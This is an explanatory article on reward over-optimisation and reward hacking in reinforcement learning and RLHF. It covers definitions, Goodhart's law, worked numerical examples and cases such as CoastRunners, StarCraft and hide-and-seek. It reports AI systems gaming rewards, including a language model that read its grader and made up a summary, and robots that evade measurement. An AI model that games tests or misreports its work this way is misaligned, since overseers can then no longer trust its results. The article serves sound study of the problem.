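# Reward over-optimisation in reinforcement learning and its effect on the data used to train reward models

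## Reinforcement learning, proxy rewards and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Suppose the designers of an agent in a simulated orchard want a supply of fruit, and give the agent one point for every apple it picks. After training, it picks without pause, whether or not anyone has a use for the apples. One question is why training produces such an agent. A second question is what happens if the designers stop counting apples and instead ask people to judge the agent's behaviour, so that a second program can learn from their answers what to reward. If those people only ever see this agent's picking, what reward will the second program learn?

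### How an agent learns from reward

The textbook on training language models from people's preferences, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each step the agent (the thermostat) observes a *state* (the temperature) and takes an *action* (turning the heater on or off). The room then warms or cools according to its own physics, so the agent influences the temperature but does not control it. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

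The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A thermostat's policy can be a single line that turns the heat on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a video game or a walking robot, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights.

A run of the agent produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions from start to end. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment moves to the next state. Designers usually cannot change how the environment responds, but changing the policy changes which trajectories are common and which almost never occur.

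The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A single reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only r₀ would count. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end.

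The choice of the discount factor γ can reverse which action is better. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that provides network coverage to a crowd while its battery runs low. It can stay and keep earning reward, or leave to recharge. Suppose, for illustration, that staying earns 10 points a step for five steps, after which the battery dies, while leaving earns nothing for five steps and then 10 points a step for twenty. Leaving is worth more at γ = 0.99 (173 points against 49), but staying is worth more at γ = 0.5 (19 points against less than 1).

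Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, improve a policy by trial and error. They run the current policy for a while, record the actions and the returns that followed them, and adjust the weights so that actions with better-than-average returns become more probable. Lambert's thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random. Suppose that at 65°F it switches the heater on half the time, and that the runs where it does so return 8 points on average, compared with 3 for the rest. The update makes "on" more probable at 65°F, so the next batch of runs contains more of that action, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

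In reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives only a score for what the agent did, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the correct answer. The algorithm therefore cannot directly reinforce an action that the agent has never tried. Bista points out that the agent's actions also affect the data it will see later, because its current policy generates the next trajectories.

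### The true reward and the proxy reward

In practice, designers have to supply the reward, and what they can write down may differ from what they want. The *true reward* measures what they want. Often nobody can compute it during training, and sometimes nobody can state it at all. The agent instead trains on a *proxy reward*, which in the orchard example is the apple count.

The thermostat's reward is a good proxy if comfort is the only concern, but a worse one if the heating bill also matters, because the formula has no term for fuel. For other tasks, a suitable reward is hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious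 formula for judging from camera pixels and joint angles whether an egg is well scrambled. The designers could write a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal, but the agent would then optimise that reward instead of the goal.

The training algorithm does not use the true reward. It increases the return, which is a sum of proxy rewards, so a higher return means behaviour closer to what the designers wanted only if they chose the proxy well.

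Researchers cannot measure performance by a true reward that nobody can compute, so they usually pick a task with a known reward, treat that reward as the true one, and hide it from the agent. Christiano and colleagues did this with a set of Atari video games, using each game's score as the true reward. According to the longer preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they covered the on-screen score with a black patch so that the agent could not read it.

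A game's score is the "true" reward only by stipulation, since a programmer wrote the formula for it and an agent's designers may want something else from the game. In the racing game Enduro, players score by overtaking other cars. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the method, mentions people for whom this score would have been a bad proxy, because they wanted the car to keep exactly level with the others.

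### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not describe in a formula. The standard example is a backflip by a simulated robot, which is easy to judge but hard to specify in terms of angles and velocities. Christiano and colleagues consider it impractical for a person to watch the agent and assign every reward, because reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to stand in for the person. It takes an observation and an action and outputs a number, which the agent receives as its reward. A reward model is also a proxy reward, but it is learned from data instead of being written as a formula by a programmer.

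The method is a cycle.

1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts short clips out of those trajectories, one to two seconds each, and shows a person two of them side by side. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.
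4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the rewards that the model predicts. The agent then acts under the new policy, which supplies the clips for the next comparisons.

In the actual system, these steps overlap. The agent keeps training while people are still answering, so the reward it is trained on changes as it learns. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which work fairly well when the reward changes.

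The people who compared the clips were mostly contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, averaging three to five seconds per pair. The two clips in a pair usually begin from different states, because the method does not assume that anyone can reset the environment to an arbitrary state. A person may therefore have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one getting up from a fall.

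The timing of the questions also matters. According to the longer preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the first comparisons use clips from an untrained policy, so that the agent has some usable reward from the start. The rate at which people answer questions then falls, roughly halving when the number of training steps doubles. Christiano and colleagues wanted plenty of answers early on, but they also needed some later, when the agent reaches states that no earlier clip had shown. After the first batch, every clip comes from the agent's own behaviour, so people can judge only what the agent has done.

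### From answers to numbers

A person's answer is a choice between two clips, and the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

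Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives an equivalent form in which only the difference appears:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

If clip A has a summed reward 2 higher than clip B, then exp(−2) = 0.135 and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/1.135 = 0.88. If the two sums are equal, the probability is 0.5. The preprint compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one will beat the other. Rewards within a clip are summed without discounting, which assumes that the person does not mind whether a good moment comes early or late.

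Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that these probabilities agree with the answers. The measure of disagreement is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A)]

and which the algorithm adds up over all the comparisons in the database. The symbol μ stands for the answer. If the person chose A, then μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0. If they called the clips equally good, both are one half. If they could not compare the clips, the pair does not enter the database.

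If A's summed reward is 2 higher than B's, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B. After a choice of B, the algorithm moves the two sums towards each other, and enough similar answers can reverse their order. The size of the change depends on how far the predicted probability of the person's answer was from 1. That gap is 0.12 for A and 0.88 for B, so an answer the model confidently predicted changes it very little. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal.

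People also press the wrong button. Under the plain formula, mistakenly choosing the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, and the fitted rewards will shift to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry value plus 0.05, which turns the 0.88 above into 0.84 and never exceeds 0.95. The same mistake then adds at most about 3 to the loss.

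Because the formula contains only the difference between two sums, the comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. For example, adding 4 to the reward at every step raises the sum for each 25-step clip, the length used in the Atari experiments, by 100. The predicted probabilities don't change, so no further comparisons could distinguish the original reward model from the shifted one. A reward of 7 from such a model is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards it gives other behaviour. This is why Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before the agent trains on it.

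The missing constant is harmless as long as all runs last equally long, since it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. If the agent can end a run early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the run and a negative one for cutting it short. The 2017 experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* largely avoided this problem because the experimenters had removed all variable-length episodes from the tasks. Their reason was instead that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals something about the task without any human judgement.

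An answer also applies to a whole clip, so the reward model has to divide the credit among the steps within it. If a two-second clip shows a robot landing well after a clumsy jump, a vote for that clip does not distinguish the landing from the jump. The model can separate them only by using other comparisons in which one appears without the other, and whether such comparisons exist depends on what the agent has been doing.

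### Where preference-trained reward models are in use

The method began with games and simulated robots, but its main use today is in language models, where it is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The policy is the language model, and a complete answer to a user's prompt replaces the clip. People compare two answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns to score answers by the same Bradley–Terry formula, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that this setting is simpler because the reward usually comes once, for the whole answer, and there is no discounting. In the standard set-up, the answer also does not determine the next prompt, so there is only a single step instead of a game's long chain of states and actions.

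RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert names Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 among the models whose developers have used it. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he presents RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, for instance with direct preference optimisation. For mathematics and code, many now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for results that a program can check. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference-trained reward models for general requests.

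## What counts as exploiting a proxy reward

The orchard agent that never stops picking gets a high apple count, but whether it is exploiting its reward depends on what its designers wanted. Any definition of an exploit therefore has to compare the proxy reward with the true reward. *Reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does poorly on the true reward. *Over-optimisation* is a process in which training raises both rewards at first, but past some point the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. An agent can hack its reward without this process if the first strategy it finds does well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one, since the true reward then never went through a period of improvement.

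Authors draw these distinctions differently. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward over-optimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, although other authors define the last two more narrowly. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, while others apply it to any exploit of an evaluation, even by a finished model. They study finished language models and count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation scores it highly. In one of their tests, a model has to summarise an article, but the file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program,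 found that it checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary. Because no training was under way, this is reward hacking only in the broader sense.

### Goodhart's law and the cleaning robot

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In reinforcement learning, the proxy reward becomes a target because the training algorithm optimises the agent to increase it.

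Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also summarises:

- *Regressional.* The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between them. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get tall players who are not the best ones.
- *Extremal.* Optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related.
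- *Causal.* The proxy and the goal go together without the proxy producing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then writes longer answers that are no better.
- *Adversarial.* An agent actively manipulates the proxy.

The harm done by optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus an error ξ. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 4 points above average on M is, on average, 2 points above average on G. The gain in G is smaller than the score suggests, but a higher M still means a better option on average. If the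 error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, huge errors are much more common than huge true values. Most of the very highest scores then come from errors, and among the top values of M the correlation with G is negative. Designers rarely know in advance which kind of error their reward contains, because they have not seen the extreme cases.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It describes reward hacking as a case where the designer's objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper calls this a generalisation of *wireheading*, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal directly. Its example is an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The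 robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could tell it about new kinds of mess.

Amodei and colleagues treat *negative side effects* as a separate problem from reward hacking. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. The robot still moves the box as intended, without gaming the reward. Later formal definitions do not preserve this distinction. If the designers care about the vase, breaking it lowers the true reward but not the proxy, so the case looks like any other gap between the two.

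### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the *expected return* of a policy π, meaning its return averaged over the trajectories it produces. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

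J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no change from one policy in the set to another raises expected proxy return while lowering expected true return. A change that raises proxy return may leave true return the same. Skalse and colleagues consider every pair of policies in the set, including those that training would not visit, because they see no reliable way to predict which policies a training run will pass through.

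Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the attic and bedroom, and the owner gains at least as much from that as they lose if the robot skips the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean.

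A proxy that ignores differences in importance may also be hackable or unhackable, depending on how large those differences are. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, and the proxy counts 1 for each. This proxy is unhackable because any two rooms together are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

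These successes depend on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it, which allows just eight policies. If the robot can also act at random (a *stochastic* policy), the previously unhackable proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has an expected return of 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, has an expected return of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Replacing the second robot with the first raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

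Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return or both rank all the policies in the same order.

The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum. For each state and action, take the discounted number of times the policy is expected to go there, multiply by the reward, and add up:

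J(π) = Σ (visits to state s with action a) × R(s, a)

Small changes in a policy's probabilities can shift these visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Each reward changes at a constant rate along any given direction, so some small shift raises one reward and lowers the other, unless both rise fastest in the same direction or one is constant. Similarly, on a hillside where altitude rises steadily to the north and temperature rises steadily to the north-east, a walker heading west-north-west climbs into colder air. In the house, such a shift increases the attic count slightly and reduces the kitchen count much more.

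A shorter argument covers agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run and remember the result. Suppose the two rewards agree on a best policy and a worst policy, and the agent uses the coin to choose between them. A third policy might have the same proxy return as a mixture with a 70 per cent chance of the best policy, but the same true return as a mixture with only a 40 per cent chance. A 55 per cent mixture then has a lower proxy return than the third policy but a higher true return, so the rewards are hackable. This can be avoided only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

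Considering only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not make a non-trivial unhackable proxy possible, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite, such a proxy always exists. Policy-gradient training adjusts probabilities gradually, so the negative result is more relevant to the agents described so far.

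One objection to this definition is that it counts almost every proxy as hackable. An apple count that ignores only how neatly the agent stacks the crates is hackable, and so is one that ignores whether the agent cuts down the trees. The definition gives only a yes or no, and doesn't measure how much true reward is at stake or how likely training is to find the bad policy. It is also symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy return and high true return as evidence against a proxy. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, and that there is no need to worry about missing such a policy. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance ε.

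The theorem still means that designers cannot find an imperfect reward that is safe under every possible course of training, so they have to limit either the policies or the optimisation to make it safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) limits the policies by applying the definition to only two, the best policy for the proxy and a reference policy. The proxy then fails only if its best policy has a higher proxy return than the reference policy but a lower true return.

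### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the reference policy, which they call the base policy, into the definition. They want to exclude two kinds of case. The first is an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed. The true reward would fall, but the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy, so calling the result a hack would be odd. The second is an agent that ends up mediocre but not clearly bad, which takes a threshold to classify.

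Their definition has two parts. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. With R̃ for the proxy and R for the true reward, the correlation is

r = average of (R̃ − mean of R̃)(R − mean of R) / (σ_R̃ σ_R),

where σ is a standard deviation and all the averages give each state and action the weight that the reference policy gives it. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower expected true return than the reference policy:

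J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

In one simulation, a few autonomous cars help regulate motorway traffic among human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards are correlated under a reference policy modelled on human driving. But an agent that optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps. Cars already on the motorway then move freely and raise the average, while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so data from ordinary driving contains hardly any situations in which average speed is high but commutes are long.

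Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same comparison in five environments. Besides traffic, they used a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets the level of lockdown, a simulator of diabetes patients in which it doses insulin, a language model trained against a reward model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy in all five. The figures below are true rewards. Where there was training, they are medians over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

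| Environment | Reference policy | Policy optimised for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The definition therefore covers cases that researchers already regarded as reward hacking. But the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether the definition excludes harmless cases. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the definition to derive a training penalty meant to restrain an agent under a learned reward.

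The definition's weak point is the choice of reference policy, which the mathematics doesn't specify. With a poor reference, fewer policies count as hacking. The tomato robot's 2.35 counts as hacking against a reference of 5.86, but it would not count against a robot that wandered about and scored 2. For a language model, the natural reference is the model before reinforcement learning, but a simulated robot that starts from random movements has no equivalent. Almost anything it learns will outperform those movements, and a correlation measured on them is weak evidence about how the reward treats a somersault.

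### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a language model that can give three answers to a prompt. Its baseline policy gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, on which the third answer scores very high.

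| Answer | Baseline probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the baseline, the average true value is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. Gans notes that the proxy and the true value vary together. Their covariance is 0.00967 and their standard deviations are 0.0704 and 0.1564, so their correlation is 0.00967 / (0.0704 × 0.1564), or about 0.88. The proxy is good by most standards, but its highest value, 0.64, is for the worst answer.

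The correlation is high because it weights each answer by how often the baseline gives it. Answers 1 and 2 make up 98 per cent of the data and the proxy ranks them correctly, so its mistake about answer 3 barely affects the correlation. But an optimiser searches for the answer with the highest proxy value, regardless of how rarely the baseline gives it.

Training does not jump to the maximum at once. In the scheme that Gans analyses, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its baseline probability times exp(proxy value / λ). The number λ sets the price of moving away from the baseline, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Working the formula through for several values gives:

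| λ | Probability of answer 3 | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The average proxy value rises steadily as λ decreases. At first, most of the gain comes from moving probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which also raises the true value. Once answer 2 has almost no probability left, the proxy can rise further only by moving probability from answer 1 to answer 3, which lowers the true value. Over-optimisation begins at a λ of about 0.035. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins only when the true value drops below the baseline's 0.743, at a λ of about 0.008, so an agent between those two points is over-optimised but not yet reward hacking.

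Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether the move to answer 3 counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. If the answers and their values stayed the same but the baseline gave answer 3 with probability 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the correlation would be about −0.27. The reward would then no longer be a proxy by their first condition, so the move would not be reward hacking, even though the optimiser ends in the same place. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the result is the same for either baseline, because the two measures rank answers 1 and 3 in opposite orders.

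### Failures that look similar

A poor result by the true reward can have other causes, and they call for different repairs.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

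This differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun agent scores poorly in the new levels on the reward it was trained on, whereas an agent that hacks its reward scores well. Changing the reward function would not have helped, since it already rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. But placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent may also fail to learn and do badly on both proxy and true return. Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability. Skalse and colleagues' definition correctly excludes such an agent, because a hack requires a gain in proxy return. Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality includes only the true return. Read literally, it would also count an agent that failed training on the proxy had left worse than the reference on both returns. The two-policy version in *Repairing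 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids this problem by also requiring the agent to beat the reference on proxy return.

*Reward tampering* means that the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or overwriting its stored score. Some researchers contrast it with gaming, in which the agent exploits a loophole in the task without corrupting that process, as when a racing boat circles for points. The cleaning robot that switches off its own camera is harder to classify, because the camera is both part of the robot and the instrument that measures its success.

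Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that the boundary between tampering and other reward hacking is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering wherever its effects appear in the environment's state. On this view, an agent that tampers is exploiting a reward function that lacks the penalty. The distinction still matters to engineers, who would fix a loophole by changing the reward function and a vulnerable sensor by protecting it.

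### A strategy that the designers come to welcome

All of these definitions take the true reward as given. That becomes awkward when an agent finds a behaviour that nobody had thought of and the designers like it. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a standard test that rewards a simulated two-legged runner mainly for forward speed. The agent learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

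If the designers wanted speed by any means, the cartwheel earns a higher proxy return and a higher true return than running, and neither formal definition gives a reason to call it a hack. If they wanted a gait for a real robot with a camera on its head, the cartwheel raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. That makes it a hack under Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is also one under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the reference policy is an ordinary run and speed was a reasonable proxy under that policy. The informal definitions leave more room for dispute. Amodei and colleagues require the behaviour to violate the spirit of the designer's intent, which excludes welcome surprises. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require an action to be "unintended", which could mean unwanted or merely unforeseen. If it means unforeseen, every inventive solution with a high score would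 count as gaming. "Unwanted" is the more useful sense, since people use reinforcement learning partly to find solutions they could not have written down.

It also matters when designers judge a behaviour. If they see the cartwheel and recognise that it does what they had wanted all along, they have learned something about the true reward, and the behaviour was never a hack. But they may instead accept it because the deadline is near and the score is high, which changes the standard to fit the result. If designers can always do that, no behaviour will ever count as reward hacking. They can tell these two cases apart more easily if they write down some unacceptable outcomes beforehand and check for them with a measure the agent did not train on.

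Skalse and colleagues mention an older case from outside reinforcement learning, in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit with its own oscillator. Instead, it found a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. That circuit would be useless to an engineer who needed an oscillator that worked without those computers nearby, but useful to one who needed a radio receiver.

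## Exploited rewards in games, simulated robots and other control tasks

Perhaps the best-known exploited reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company's researchers assumed the score would still reflect how well an agent raced, and so included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms.

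The agent steered into an isolated lagoon, turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets on every lap, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, argues that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. The agent can keep scoring endlessly only because the targets come back and three of them are close together. If each target had counted only once, the agent would have had to move along the course to score more. A designer who read only the scoring rule could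 easily have missed that the course made endless scoring possible.

OpenAI suggested several remedies but did not report testing any of them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish. People could rate its runs, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have kept it from circling. Or a system could learn from many similar games what players are usually supposed to do. That inference might go wrong, for example if an agent had practised on games where leaving the road has minor consequences and then met one where the consequences are serious.

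### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases caused by a flawed reward and cases caused by a flawed environment. When the reward is flawed, as in CoastRunners, the agent stays within the intended rules of the environment but earns points for something other than the goal. When the environment is flawed, the reward may measure the goal well enough, but a bug or missing rule lets the agent collect the reward without doing the task. Designers usually repair a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a flawed environment by fixing the bug or adding the rule.

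The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, has produced both kinds of failure. Each learning agent controls one unit of an army and has to coordinate with the others to defeat an enemy. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to spare those units, let the shields recover and then damage them again. The reward was flawed because the designers wanted victories but rewarded damage.

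In other early experiments on the benchmark, the designers left out such intermediate rewards. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they watched the agents play. The units were running out of the area where the learning system controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought the battle. The reward had correctly measured success in battle, but the agents had not learned to fight. The designers changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over. If the designers had instead penalised the agents for every handover, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flawed reward. They accept that the line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together.

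A hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2020 shows how long experimenters may have to keep fixing exploits. Two teams of agents moved around a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. One team earned reward for hiding and the other for finding them. The playground at first had no edge, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The experimenters then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

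The teams then developed strategies the experimenters had hoped for, such as barricading doorways with boxes and using ramps to climb over walls. Later, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker would bring a box to a ramp, climb on top and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at a certain angle passed through the wall and out of the game. The reward matched the rules of hide-and-seek throughout, but it had no term for strategies that a person might use, which the experimenters also wanted to see.

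### How often it happens

Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, which represent the work of more than 100 researchers. The scientists involved recounted 16 of them for the collection. The cases establish that such exploits occur, and often how they worked, but not how common they are, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Less striking failures are probably missing too, such as a bad proxy reward that makes a heating controller slightly wasteful.

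Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a rate under controlled conditions. They generated small artificial tasks, including grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, and drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, for each. R₀ served as the true reward. The proxies were blends of the two:

R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

The proxy is the true reward at t = 0 and a separate random draw at t = 1. For each proxy, Karwowski and colleagues increased the strength of optimisation in steps and recorded the true return. Across 30,400 data points, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

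That percentage depends on the mix of tasks and blends, and more proxies near t = 0 would presumably have lowered it. The experiment cannot show where on this scale the rewards that people write for real tasks would fall. It does show that over-optimisation can arise without a clever loophole or a buggy simulator, since these rewards were random numbers.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the fall geometrically, using the visit counts that determine a policy's expected return. The achievable counts form a solid with flat faces and corners. An optimiser that always climbs in the steepest direction moves through this solid in straight lines and turns whenever it meets a new face. Returns change at a constant rate along a straight line, so the true return can switch from rising to falling only at a turn, while the proxy return keeps rising.

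### Larger networks and sudden drops

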